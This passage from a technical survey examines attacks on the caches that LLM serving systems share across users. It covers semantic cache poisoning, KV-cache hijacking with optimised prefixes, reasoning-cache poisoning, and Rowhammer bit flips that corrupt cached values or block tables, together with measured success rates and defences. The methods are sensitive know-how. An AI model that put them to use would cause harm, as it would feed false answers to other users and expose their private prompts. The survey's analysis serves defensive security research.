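The consequences are worse when the cache holds actions. In a test with an agent that calls software tools, 90.6 percent of requests hit the wrong entry and answer accuracy fell from 87.0 to 3.2 percent. In a demonstration with a trading agent, a user who asked about market news triggered a cached order to sell shares.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, get similar results with an attacker who has fewer technical means. This attacker is a standard user who targets a question rather than a particular person. Each test placed the poisoned entry among 1,000 honest ones. The victim received the attacker's answer in 88 percent of trials on GPTCache, and in 76 to 93 percent on services from Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, depending on the service and the style of the poisoned question. When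 the attacker had no inside knowledge, 95.7 percent of rewordings of the target question also returned the poisoned answer. This fell to 70.0 percent when the attacker knew the embedding model, because that attacker had tuned the entry to the question's exact wording.

The researchers ran these experiments in their own cloud accounts, and the "other users" were simulated users of a single application. The experiments show that one user can poison another's answers when their application has a shared semantic cache, but they do not show that one Amazon customer can poison another's cache.

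The two studies of semantic poisoning appear to conflict on whether a stricter threshold helps. Wu and colleagues saw poisoned hits fall sharply above 0.75, whereas Wu, Wang and colleagues saw little change until 0.95. This is probably partly because the second group usually sent the exact question the attacker had targeted, while the first used customers' own wordings, which the attacker had not seen. The two groups also used different embedding models, and similarity scores are not comparable across models. A threshold that accepts every honest rewording can be 0.56 for one model and 0.90 for another, so advice to "set the threshold to 0.9" is of little use unless it specifies the model.

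Honest entries were a more reliable obstacle in the tests by Wu, Wang and colleagues. Attacks succeeded less often when the stored questions closely resembled the target, though the number of stored questions made little difference. An attacker can get around expiry by renewing the poisoned entry. Alibaba's service discards entries after ten seconds by default, but the researchers estimate that renewing one for a whole day would cost about 90 cents.

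### Checking the answer as well as the question

Filters that inspect questions one at a time do poorly because a poisoned question can look normal. Wu, Wang and colleagues had more success measuring how improbable the stored answer is under a language model, given the new question. They acknowledge that this works best for factual questions. An answer promoting an obscure brand of headset, for example, is not an improbable reply to "What is the best VR device today?"

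*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that attackers control their questions completely but the model's answers much less. Its cache stores the opening of each answer along with the question. When a new question matches a stored one, the model generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the service returns the stored answer only if the two openings are similar.

The paper proves that this check catches an attack with a probability of at least 1 − *p*₂, where *p*₂ is the chance that two texts with clearly different meanings pass as similar. The proof assumes that the attacker's answer differs substantially from the genuine one and that the difference is visible in the opening. In the main tests, the share of poisoned entries that reached a victim fell from 80 percent to zero for key collisions, and from 95 percent to 1 percent for one type of semantic poisoning.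 The hardest type still got through 14 percent of the time. Honest rewordings matched 93 percent of the time, down from 100 percent.

The extra check takes 108.5 milliseconds per match on two high-end GPUs. If a faster component drafts the tokens and the main model verifies them, the time falls to 68.6 milliseconds, or to 50.0 with a separate small model as the drafter. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the answers are. In the cost model of Liang and colleagues, the average cost per question is

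*C* = *c*ₑ + *h* · *c*ₗ + (1 − *h* · *a*) · *D*

where *c*ₑ is the cost of the embedding and search, *h* the share of questions that match, *c*ₗ the cost of the check, *a* the share of matches that pass it, and *D* the cost of a full answer. For answers of 128 tokens, the cache pays for itself if 1.5 percent of questions match. For answers of 32 tokens, almost half must match, since generating 20 tokens is then most of the work the cache was supposed to save.

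The assumptions leave gaps. An attacker can let the model give the true answer first and add the falsehood later, which succeeded in 17 percent of attempts, although the result often contradicted itself. Short factual errors are a more serious problem. Liang and colleagues give two examples of poisoned answers, one claiming that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the other that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level. Both have a similarity of about 0.82 to the genuine opening, above that configuration's threshold of 0.70, so the check would accept them.

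Zhang, Yao and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. They set each defence to reject 5 percent of honest matches and tried about 2,400 poisoned entries. LaCache blocked every key collision but only 37 to 39 percent of fluent entries with plausible wrong answers. Their own defence deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the remainder is closer to the new question. The remainder of a poisoned entry usually is closer, because the part that steers the answer has no counterpart in the victim's question. The defence also checks whether the stored answer depended on the deleted part, so that harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" do not count against an entry.

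This defense blocked 82.0 to 98.2 percent of entries, depending on the type of attack, and added at most about a tenth of a millisecond per match. It assumes that the model answers any plain rewording correctly and that the stored question contains everything the attacker submitted. If an attacker exploited an error the model makes anyway, there would be nothing to delete.

### What the fixes remove

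Wu and colleagues reported the flaws to the developers, and six projects confirmed them: vLLM, SGLang, GPTCache, AIBrix, rtp-llm and LMDeploy. The reports led to three entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, which the paper does not name. CVE-2025-25183 describes the same prefix-cache flaw, and vLLM fixed it in version 0.7.2. Each software change removes a different assumption that the attacks relied on.

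| Change | Adopted by | Assumption it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Secret random value in the hash | vLLM, AIBrix | The attacker can compute the service's keys in advance |
| SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function | vLLM, as an option | The attacker can find two texts with the same key |
| Serialisation that includes the shape and standard format of media | vLLM, TensorRT-LLM | Different media files can look identical to the hash function |
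| A language model that reviews semantic matches | GPTCache, as an option | Similar embeddings are enough to release a stored answer |

A random value leaves collisions possible but makes them a matter of luck. The advisory, as reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), estimates one collision per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages averaging 300 tokens. The figure is easy to check. At 16 tokens to a block, each message fills 18 blocks, so the cache holds 900,000 keys. Python's hash has 2⁶⁴ possible values. The chance that any of a new request's 18 keys equals a stored one is then

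18 × 900,000 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³,

or about one in 1.1 trillion. Wu and colleagues arrive at nearly the same number and put the attacker's bill at about $88 million. Even that would buy a collision with some message in the cache, not with a chosen one. The protection lasts only while the value stays secret, and a service that shares one cache across many machines has to share the secret among them too.

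SHA-256 does not depend on a secret. Wu and colleagues estimate that finding any two texts with the same key would take about 2¹²⁸ computations, and matching a text someone else had chosen about 2²⁵⁵. The function is ten times slower than the one vLLM used, but it adds only 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or one to two milliseconds for a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

Fixes for semantic caches are weaker. GPTCache's reviewing model cut poisoned hits from 66 to 27 percent, but it can add 0.2 to 3 seconds of latency. Alibaba confirmed to Wu, Wang and colleagues that the risk exists and promised a warning in its documentation, while Amazon and Microsoft said they were still investigating. Giving each user a separate cache would stop one user from poisoning another's answers, but it would also remove most of the benefit of caching, since one person seldom asks the same thing twice.

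A strong hash can protect a prefix cache, but it would stop a semantic cache from matching reworded questions. If the service hashed each question with SHA-256, a poisoned question would no longer match an honest one, but the cache would recognise only exact repeats. Hashing the embeddings fails too, because two rewordings have slightly different embeddings and would get unrelated hashes. A designer could first round the embeddings so that nearby ones become identical, but a poisoned question could then collide with an honest one in the rounding, before the hash is applied. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attacked a cache that groups embeddings in this way and produced matches in more than 80 percent of cases.

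Adding a secret string to every question before computing its embedding is also less effective than it would be in an exact cache, where it would completely change every key. Here it lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, because an embedding model is built to give similar embeddings to texts that differ slightly in wording.

Exact matching with a strong hash prevents this in a prefix cache, because a hit then means that the two texts are identical from the beginning. But a position-independent cache can match a passage exactly and still return keys and values that depend on text an attacker placed before it.

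## How can harmless text carry an attacker's influence through the cache?

A passage's stored keys and values depend on the text before it because of the way information moves between the model's layers. In the first layer, the model computes a token's key and value from that token alone. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens, and the next layer computes its keys and values from the result. Leaving out normalisation and the steps that treat each token separately, one layer changes token *t* as follows:

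*h*ₜ′ = *h*ₜ + *W*ₒ · Attention(*q*ₜ, *K*₁:ₜ, *V*₁:ₜ)

*k*ₜ′ = *W*ₖ *h*ₜ′

Here *h*ₜ is the list of numbers representing the token as it enters the layer, *h*ₜ′ is the list as it leaves, *k*ₜ′ is the token's key in the next layer, and *W*ₒ and *W*ₖ are fixed weights. Values are computed the same way. By the last layer, the keys and values of a company's refund policy have been influenced by everything that preceded the policy in that request, and deleting the earlier text's own cache entries does not remove that influence.

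Zhang and colleagues, who built HIJACKKV, measured the traces by putting various texts in front of the same passage and comparing its keys and values with those of the passage alone. The keys differed by about 50 percent and the values by about 25 percent. In a separate test, a random disturbance of 20 percent was enough to change the model's output.

Correcting a cached passage's position does not remove an attacker's influence. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a passage that moves needs new rotations. *MiniPIC* (Ordonez and Parnell, 2026) stores the keys unrotated and rotates them only when a request needs them, which lets several requests use one copy at different positions. But as Zhu and colleagues point out, changing the rotation does not recompute the passage in its new context.

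### Two rules for a match

Zhang and colleagues write the two kinds of cache hit as equations. Let *X* be a new prompt and *X̃* a sequence the service has already processed. Let *K̃* be the stored keys, and *K* the keys the model would compute for *X* from scratch.

- **Prefix hit:** if *X*[1:*S*] = *X̃*[1:*S*], then *K̃*[1:*S*] = *K*[1:*S*].
- **Position-independent hit:** if *X*[*a*:*b*] = *X̃*[*m*:*n*], then in general *K̃*[*m*:*n*] ≠ *K*[*a*:*b*].

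Prefix caching is safe here because a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, and the cache reuses them only when all of those tokens match. An attacker can create an entry that the victim will reuse only by submitting the same opening as the victim, and the cached result is what the victim would have computed anyway, apart from rounding. Zhang and colleagues therefore call prefix caching secure, which is right for this attack as long as lookup keys do not collide and memory stays intact.

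The second rule ignores everything before position *m* in the cached sequence. Suppose a service opens every conversation with the same instruction, A. An attacker sends a steering text, P, followed by a company's refund FAQ, F. The service processes A, P and F in order and caches all three. Later a customer pastes in the FAQ and asks a question, Q, so the service must process A, F and Q.

| Customer's chunk | With prefix caching | With position-independent reuse |
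|---|---|---|
| A, the instruction | Reused, correctly | Reused, correctly |
| F, the FAQ | No match, because P preceded F in the cached request; computed afresh after A | Reused as the model computed it after A and P |
| Q, the question | Computed using the correct state of F | Computed using a state of F that carries traces of P |

The model answers Q from keys and values that it computed while P was present, even though the customer's request contains none of P and the service never loads P's own cache entries.

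The inequality in the second rule shows only that the stored state is wrong for the new request, which reduces accuracy somewhat even without an attack. In one test without an attacker by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73 percent of questions correctly without reuse and 58 percent when the cache supplied 30 percent of the context. Only experiments can show whether an attacker can choose *how* the state is wrong.

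### HIJACKKV: a popular passage with a hidden prefix

In HIJACKKV, which Zhang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2026, the attacker chooses a passage that many people submit, a question those people might ask about it, and a false answer. On their own computer, the attacker searches for a text that, when placed before the passage, shifts the passage's keys and values towards the false answer. The attacker then sends that text and the passage to the service as an ordinary request.

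The attacker must know that the service reuses chunks across users, but doesn't need to know which tokens it recomputes. In the white-box setting, the attacker runs the search on an exact copy of the service's model. In the black-box setting, they use a different model.

The main experiments used three open models of about 8 billion parameters in the white-box setting, with 200 questions from each of four general and medical collections. Cached text made up 30 percent of each victim's context. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94 percent in a single attempt. Averaging their detailed results shows that this is the share of questions whose answer changed at all. The attacker's chosen answer appeared for 90 percent of questions.

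These averages include tests in which the service recomputed a tenth of the cached tokens to restore accuracy. *CacheBlend* (2024) introduced a method that uses the text actually preceding the tokens to recompute the small share whose cached keys and values are furthest off. *EPIC* (2024) uses a simpler rule that recomputes the first tokens of each chunk. The attacker's chosen false answer still appeared in about 88 percent of cases with CacheBlend's rule and 87 percent with EPIC's.

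Two tests that made the attack harder used only Llama-3.1-8B and one collection of questions. In the first, Zhang and colleagues lowered the hit rate, their term for the share of the victim's context that came from the cache, to 10 percent. The attacker's chosen answer appeared in 67 percent of cases on average. In the second, the cache went back to supplying 30 percent of the context, but the service recomputed half of the cached tokens, and the chosen answer's frequency fell to 39 percent.

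Recomputation appears to do more than reduce the amount of poisoned state. In the second test, about 15 percent of the context remained poisoned. When the cache supplied 20 percent of the context and the service recomputed a tenth of that, 18 percent remained poisoned, yet the attack succeeded twice as often, at 78 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to recomputation refreshing the most influential entries. Their own figures make this doubtful. At 50 percent recomputation, recomputing randomly chosen tokens cut the success rate to 31 percent, compared with 38 percent for CacheBlend's rule and 49 percent for EPIC's.

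How often the attack succeeds depends heavily on the wording of the attacker's text. Random text before the passage never produced the false answer, so a mismatched context alone is not enough to steer the model. A plain instruction to give that answer worked 17.5 percent of the time, and a paragraph of misinformation worked 23.5 percent of the time. The optimised text worked every time under the same conditions.

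The effect also persisted when the victim's prompt changed. Rewording the question left the success rate at 94 percent. The rate averaged 55 percent with 1,024 tokens of unrelated conversation before the question, and 47 percent with 2,048 tokens. All of these figures are for requests that had loaded the poisoned entry. In the main experiments the entry was already in the cache, so the figures do not include the chance of getting it there.

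### R²ECAP: reasoning that the service throws away

R²ECAP (Zhu et al., October 2026) applies the same principle to a service that retrieves its past responses to help with similar questions. The service keeps the keys and values of its final responses but discards the reasoning that led to them.

The attacker can only chat with the model and choose whether the service stores the result. They first steer the model into producing misleading reasoning, *R*₁, which changes a condition of the problem. They then get it to produce a response, *R*₂, which looks normal and contains the answer they want. The service computes *R*₂ after *R*₁ but stores only *R*₂.

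Zhu and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on science questions and two sets of programming tasks. In the programming tasks, the attacker tried to cause a small fault, such as sorting in the wrong order or skipping a check that a file exists. The attack succeeded in 40 to 79 percent of cases when the attacker knew the victim's exact question, and in 16 to 46 percent when the service retrieved poisoned entries for different but related questions.

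The best results, 37 to 46 percent, came from a set of programming tasks in which all the questions in a group shared the same fault. On the science questions, the attack scored only 20 to 24 percent, while random guessing would pick the attacker's option 25 percent of the time because each question has four options. Zhu and colleagues give no rate without the cache alongside these figures, so the science results are no evidence that the attack carries over from one question to another.

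The store in these tests also held only the attacker's entries, so every retrieval returned poisoned material. With unpoisoned entries present, some retrievals would return those instead. The researchers built the store directly from prepared traces and tested separately whether an attacker could obtain suitable traces through conversation. Within 20 calls to the model, this worked in 94 percent of trials when the conversation needed two rounds, and in 27 percent when it needed three. No experiment ran the whole attack, from the attacker's first message to a victim's answer.

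To test the claim of stealth, Zhu and colleagues ran the retained responses through a widely used prompt-injection detector, which flagged 1 percent of them. But the text of *R*₂ is not entirely harmless, because it still contains the wrong answer or the faulty program. A detector trained to recognise hostile instructions would not be expected to flag a wrong answer, but a reviewer who solved the problem or ran the code might have caught many more of these responses.

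Both the discarded reasoning and the visible wrong answer could contribute to the effect. To separate them, Zhu and colleagues compared the stored state of *R*₂ with a state computed from *R*₂ alone. The stored state was more effective for every model and dataset, so the discarded reasoning contributes. A smaller experiment isolated its contribution better, using pairs of hidden traces that differed only in the answer they named, each followed by the same passage, which named neither answer. In 83 of 96 pairs, the model's preference shifted towards the answer in the hidden trace. On average, the shift roughly doubled the odds of one answer relative to the other, which often leaves the final answer unchanged.

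### How this differs from prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text, such as an email or a web page, that the model will process for someone else. Because the instructions are part of the victim's input when the model answers, a filter could in principle find them, and so could an investigator who read the logs afterwards.

With HIJACKKV, the victim's input contains no hostile text. The only hostile text is in the attacker's own request, which the service may have processed hours earlier. Zhang and colleagues do not allow their attacker to tamper with documents that the service retrieves for the victim. An engineer who investigated a complaint by repeating the customer's prompt with an empty cache would get the correct answer.

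R²ECAP lies in between. The victim submits no hostile text, but the service adds a stored response to the victim's context, and the text of that response contains the wrong answer. This resembles planting a false document in a database that a model searches, except that the planted response has more influence than its text alone would give it.

A service might sometimes catch HIJACKKV by filtering the attacker's request before caching anything. That request contains the full steering text, and optimised text of this kind seldom reads like natural language. Zhang and colleagues claim that text-level defences cannot stop the attack. They are right about checks on the victim's request, but they did not test a filter on the attacker's.

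### Do real services meet the assumptions?

Like vLLM, the serving engine TensorRT-LLM reuses cached prefixes across requests by default, according to NVIDIA's *KV Cache System* documentation. Position-independent reuse is much rarer. Ordonez and Parnell of IBM Research note that many proposed methods have no implementation fast enough for production.

LMCache, the commercial example that Zhang and colleagues give, supports CacheBlend, but operators have to switch it on by starting the server with a special engine, according to LMCache's *CacheBlend* page. The project's technical report, *LMCache* (2025), describes its ordinary sharing between queries as prefix reuse. UCM, a second open-source project, also offers the method, according to its *CacheBlend* documentation. Anyone who wants the feature can therefore use it, but that does not show how many services do, let alone how many use it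 across customers who do not trust each other.

When an operator enables its special engine, LMCache comes close to meeting HIJACKKV's requirements. According to LMCache's *Overview*, the engine records a fingerprint of each chunk whenever the service stores a request, so later requests can match chunks that first appeared in the middle of someone else's prompt. LMCache supports salts, but requests without one all share the same empty salt.

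Changes in model design have also limited position-independent reuse. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hypic* that several recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi-Linear, replace at least three quarters of their attention layers with layers that keep one running summary per request. These layers don't store a separate key and value for each token, so earlier position-independent methods don't work on them. Services that run such models therefore normally use prefix caching. Hypic is the first system to offer position-independent reuse for them.

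A more important limit is that the attacker's text must precede a chunk when the service first computes it. In EPIC, the operator submits each chunk to the model on its own in a separate step. CacheBlend also combines individually computed chunks, *KVLink* does the same with whole documents, and *CacheWeave* (2026) even defines position-independent caching as encoding each chunk independently. No user's text precedes a chunk in such a system, so an attacker has nothing to control. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that HIJACKKV is less applicable there, and most relevant where a service caches chunks from live conversations. Their tests apply the recomputation rules of CacheBlend and EPIC to chunks that an attacker's text has already influenced. The results show that those rules repair such chunks poorly, but not that an attacker could poison either system as its designers describe it.

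Some designs make the separation depend on users. In MiniPIC, special markers in a prompt show where a chunk begins, and the engine leaves everything before the marker out of the lookup key. Ordonez and Parnell warn that misplaced markers can cause false hits, and leave the checking to the user or to software outside the engine. That is reasonable for one company's own application, but in a service open to strangers, an attacker would be one of the users responsible for placing markers correctly.

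Zhang and colleagues conclude that HIJACKKV is most practical for moderately popular material, such as shared documents, code files and instructions for software agents, because cache entries from honest users tend to protect the most popular passages and few victims load unpopular ones.

R²ECAP requires a service that lets users save entries to a store that other users draw on. The reasoning caches that Zhu and colleagues cite are research systems. A company's internal assistant might work this way, with employees saving answers they found useful, but the attacker would then have to be an employee or someone using an employee's account. A public service that let strangers save reasoning for each other would be obviously risky even without hidden state.

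The last assumption concerns the model the attacker practices on. In the black-box tests, Zhang and colleagues searched for texts on Llama-3.1-8B and used them against other models. The attacker's chosen answer appeared in about 37 percent of cases against Llama-3.3-70B, and the rates were similar against the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Against two of the smaller models, the answer changed about 90 percent of the time but became the attacker's chosen answer in only 13 percent of cases. An attacker with a substitute model can therefore often change an answer, but can choose the new one much less reliably. An attacker who knows which model the service runs does not need a substitute if anyone can download that model's weights.

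R²ECAP does not depend on a copy of the model, because its traces are ordinary language. The same pairs of traces worked on all three models without changes. Zhu and colleagues also ran HIJACKKV on their own tasks, with a smaller search budget than its designers used, and it succeeded in only 2 to 68 percent of cases even with full access to the model. R²ECAP did better in eight of the nine comparisons and took about 10 seconds per sample instead of 800. These differences in setup make this a poor test of HIJACKKV at its best, but the results suggest that the 94 percent figure depends heavily on the search budget and the tasks.

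### Defences

Zhang and colleagues tested two rules for recomputing tokens as a defence. One combined CacheBlend's and EPIC's choices of which tokens to recompute, and the other chose the tokens most relevant to the user's question. The table shows how often the attacker's chosen answer appeared and each setting's overhead relative to the lowest.

| Cached tokens recomputed | Combined rule: attack success | Cost | Relevance rule: attack success | Cost |
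|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 | 35.5% | 2.06 |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63 | 22.5% | 2.97 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 | 13.0% | 4.02 |

Recomputing 80 percent of the cached tokens removes most of the benefit of caching, and the attack still succeeds more than one time in ten. An attacker can also include recomputation in the local search, which raised the success rate by up to 19 percent, even when the attacker guessed the service's recomputation method wrong.

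Discarding suspicious entries worked less well. Two existing defences, designed against jailbreaks and prompt injection, removed half of the cached entries, but the attack still succeeded 79 percent of the time. With methods that compress the cache, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. Both kinds of method tend to keep entries that receive a lot of attention, including the poisoned ones.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a service could recompute part of a chunk and refuse to reuse the rest if the stored numbers differ too much from the recomputed ones. They did not test this. The check would need a threshold that separates poisoned chunks from clean ones, which could be hard to set because an ordinary change of context already alters keys by about half.

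Zhu and colleagues recommend that a service inspect everything that contributed to a cache entry, including the prompt and the discarded reasoning, before storing the entry. They did not test this either, and they note that it would add to the cost of moderation.

The more thorough remedy is to compute every shared chunk on its own, as EPIC's design does, before another user can load it. The stored state then depends only on the chunk's text, which the later user has also submitted. Hypic extends this to models with running summaries. If *S*₁ is the summary after the first segment, the summary after the second is *T*₂*S*₁ + *S*₂, where the service computes *T*₂ and *S*₂ from the second segment alone. Computing chunks this way requires one extra pass over each chunk that first appeared inside a live request, and it loses the accuracy that selective recomputation was meant to restore.

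For a reasoning cache, the same remedy would mean recomputing *R*₂ without *R*₁. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues indicates that this would weaken R²ECAP. But the text of *R*₂ would still contain the wrong answer, so the service would also need a way to check whether stored answers are correct.

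## What changes if the attacker can also corrupt memory?

Strong hashes, exact matching and clean recomputation protect a cache only if the data in memory stays as the engine wrote it. A Rowhammer attack can change that data without writing to it. DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row at short intervals. A program that accesses one row often enough between refreshes can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. The program accesses only its own memory, so the operating system's memory protection doesn't block it.

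An attacker using Rowhammer has to run code on the victim's machine, not just send prompts, and has to have data in the same memory chips as the victim's. Both are possible when a cloud company lets several customers take turns on one GPU or runs several customers' programs on one server.

### Which hardware is vulnerable?

Researchers discovered Rowhammer more than a decade ago in the main memory of ordinary computers. They have since caused bit flips in three generations of that memory, DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5. Chip makers added defences that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but in 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google bypassed them on DDR5 with an attack called Phoenix. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, the team tested 15 modules, all from SK Hynix, on one AMD platform. Other makers' modules may behave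 differently.

The first bit flips on a separate graphics card also came in 2025, when Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced eight on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The project's website (GPUHammer) reports none on an A100, a data-centre card that uses another type of memory, HBM. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but still none on the HBM cards they tested. Large providers mostly run their models on HBM cards, so the demonstrated danger is greatest for services that rent cheaper cards.

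Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that reveal when data has changed. On the A6000, one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data. The card can correct one flipped bit in that unit and detect two, but three can look like one, and the card then changes the wrong bit and keeps running. With ECC on, the GPUThor attack caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it missed. These detected errors came about once an hour, and each stopped every program on the card until a reset. ECC therefore turned most of the corruption into outages, which protects integrity but reduces availability.

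Lin and colleagues also used errors of both kinds to take full control of the host machine, in a single-tenant setting. An attacker who did this on a shared machine could read everyone's text directly and would not need to tamper with a KV cache. Attacks on the cache matter more when the attacker can't take over the host, or wants the service to appear to work normally.

On these workstation cards, ECC takes up 6.25 percent of memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent. The cloud company that supplied three of the four GPUThor cards gave customers no way to turn ECC on. According to a security advisory from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity for research, NVIDIA still recommends ECC after GPUThor and advises enabling it first on shared GDDR6 systems.

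TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that some newer NVIDIA cards have ECC inside the memory chips and switch it on automatically. The ETH Zurich group says in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) that this kind of ECC did not stop the Phoenix attack on DDR5. Lin and colleagues leave to future work whether it stops Rowhammer attacks on GPUs.

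### One wrong bit in a shared instruction

In April 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura studied what a single flip would do to a prompt opening that many users share. The damage depends on which bit of a stored number changes. Their models store each number in 16 bits, which normally represent

*v* = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + *m* / 128)

where *s* is the sign (bit 15), *e* the exponent (bits 14 to 7) and *m* the fraction (bits 6 to 0). Flipping bit 0 changes the number by less than 1 percent, and flipping bit 15 reverses its sign. Flipping bit 14 multiplies or divides it by 2¹²⁸, or makes it infinite or meaningless.

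They flipped bits only in values, because attention passes errors in values directly to its output. If a value changes by *Δ* and the current token gives it a weight of *a*, the output changes by *a* × *Δ*. An error in a key first changes an attention score, and softmax then spreads that change over the weights of all the tokens.

The researchers simulated the bit flips in software, using vLLM with Qwen3-8B. In each trial, they flipped one bit of a randomly chosen number in the six shared blocks and compared the answers before and after. They ran 30 trials for each of the 16 bit positions at each of five batch sizes, 2,400 in total. In 60 control trials without a flip, every answer stayed the same.

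At 13 of the 16 positions (bits 0 to 11 and bit 15), the model produced gibberish in fewer than 1 percent of trials. Flips at these positions changed between 20 and 50 percent of answers on average, depending on the position, and the changed answers remained fluent and on topic. In one changed answer, a request for the name of an atom "such as 'Hydrogen' or 'Helium'" became "such as 'Hydrogen' or 'Oxygen'". Flips at bit 14 changed 92 percent of answers and produced gibberish in 127 of 150 trials, which an operator would soon notice. A changed answer is not necessarily wrong, and Yamamoto and Matsuura measured correctness separately in November.

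The flips affected only requests that shared the damaged opening. In 120 further trials, a second group of requests with a different opening ran alongside the first, and none of its answers changed. An operator who watched the average quality of all answers might therefore miss the problem.

In each of 240 runs on two models, the researchers flipped one bit and then sent 100 requests. The share of changed answers stayed roughly constant across those requests because the engine never rewrites a full block, so the damaged one stayed in the cache. At bit 6 on Qwen3-8B, one flip changed about 52 of the next 100 answers. These runs did not put enough pressure on the cache to evict the block, but heavy traffic with many different prompts might.

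### What ideal bit targeting assumes

Yamamoto and Matsuura use the term "ideal bit targeting" for the assumption that an attacker can flip any single bit they choose. Real Rowhammer attacks are much less flexible because only some cells flip, each tends to flip in one direction, and the attacker has to control memory next to the target even though manufacturers do not publish the layout.

A physical attack would have to detect that the shared prompt prefix is in the cache, flip a suitable bit, and make that flip land in one of the shared blocks. Other researchers have shown the first step by measuring response times. For the second, they have flipped bits 6 and 14 of 16-bit numbers on a GPU, but not bit 15. Nobody has yet shown the third step for a long-lived shared block.

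GPUThor makes the second step much easier on some cards. One block of Qwen3-8B's cache takes up 2.25 mebibytes, so the six shared blocks take up 13.5. If vulnerable bits are spread evenly and ECC is off, the expected number in those blocks on an A6000 is

- at GPUHammer's rate of 16 per gigabyte: 16 × 13.5 / 1,024 ≈ 0.2
- at GPUThor's rate of 114,488 per gigabyte: 114,488 × 13.5 / 1,024 ≈ 1,500

An attacker would probably have found no vulnerable bits there in 2025 but would find plenty now. The main obstacle now is getting access to the right neighbouring memory.

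Yamamoto and Matsuura defend a worst-case study as the standard way to measure how serious a weakness is before anyone can exploit it fully. In research on model weights, for example, software simulations showed which bit flips would ruin a model, and physical attacks followed. Yamamoto and Matsuura want protection in place before the same happens to caches, and they point out that accidental memory errors could do the same damage without an attacker. The precedent is reasonable, but weights are an easier target than caches because they stay in one place for as long as the model runs.

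### CacheTrap: a physical flip in one request

Al Nahian and colleagues report going further towards a physical attack with CacheTrap, which corrupts the short-lived cache of a single request while the model is processing it. The attack flips a bit in a value belonging to the last token of the prompt, which strongly influences the first token of the answer.

The tests used five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions that each had a few possible answers. One flip produced the attacker's chosen answer at least 97 percent of the time. The attacker can use a public model to find which number to corrupt, and the same location works on a privately fine-tuned version because the largest cached values stay in the same places. The tests only covered picking an answer from a short list, so they don't show that one flip could control a whole paragraph of output.

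Al Nahian and colleagues say they carried out the whole attack on an A6000 by physically flipping a bit in the value their search had identified. A flip took 23 to 32 milliseconds, well within the 226 milliseconds the model needed to process a 512-token prompt. Their account is brief and partly inconsistent. They describe the flipped bit as both bit 15 and the top bit of the exponent, but bit 15 is the sign bit in the number format they name.

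Other researchers disagree about what this part of the paper shows. Yamamoto and Matsuura accept it as physical validation of the attack. Wang and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as a search for sensitive bits and a separate reproduction of GPUHammer's flips. On either reading, each flip affects one request, and the attacker has to time the flip to that request.

### BlockJack: the same flip in two different rows

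BlockJack (Wang and colleagues) corrupts the block table instead of the stored values. Models often tolerate a small error in a stored value, but even a small error in a block number sends the engine to a different block. If that block exists, the engine has no basis for rejecting the number.

Suppose the attacker's text is in physical block 9 and the victim's is in block 13. In binary these are 1001 and 1101, which differ by one bit.

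| Row that changes | Entry before | Entry after | What happens | Property broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's | 9 (1001) | 13 (1101) | The attacker's request uses the victim's text | Confidentiality |
| The victim's | 13 (1101) | 9 (1001) | The victim's request uses the attacker's text | Integrity |

In one test of the first kind, the victim asked about treatment for stage 2 lung cancer and the attacker asked about flu. After the change, the model's reply to the attacker discussed surgery, chemotherapy and radiation for lung cancer, while the victim's reply stayed the same. Changing a single entry exposed the victim's information on all seven models tested: two versions each of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and one of Phi-3.5. The attacker learns a diagnosis but can't tell whose it is without other information about who was using the service.

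The attack's success depends on which block the attacker's entry points to. When it pointed to the victim's formatting tokens instead of the question, the reply shrank to a single token and revealed nothing.

### Targeted and untargeted redirection

In a targeted attack, the attacker knows which block number holds the text they want. This is possible on a newly started engine because it assigns block numbers in ascending order. An attacker who knows the service's settings and prompt format can work out which numbers the victim's request and their own will get. This may still work after the engine has handled some requests, if enough numbers remain unassigned and the attacker can estimate how many requests came before.

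Once the engine has used every number, the order in which it reuses them depends on everyone's past requests, so the attacker can no longer target a particular tenant. The changed entry might expose a random tenant's text, give a random tenant the attacker's text, or do nothing useful. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often each happens.

A busy service with prefix caching would soon reach this stage, because the engine takes unused blocks before it reclaims cached ones. A 40-gibibyte cache holds 327,680 tokens at 128 kibibytes per token, so a service that adds 5,000 new tokens a second would fill it in just over a minute. Targeted attacks are therefore most plausible shortly after a restart, or on services that start a new engine whenever a request arrives.

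### Less urgent medical advice

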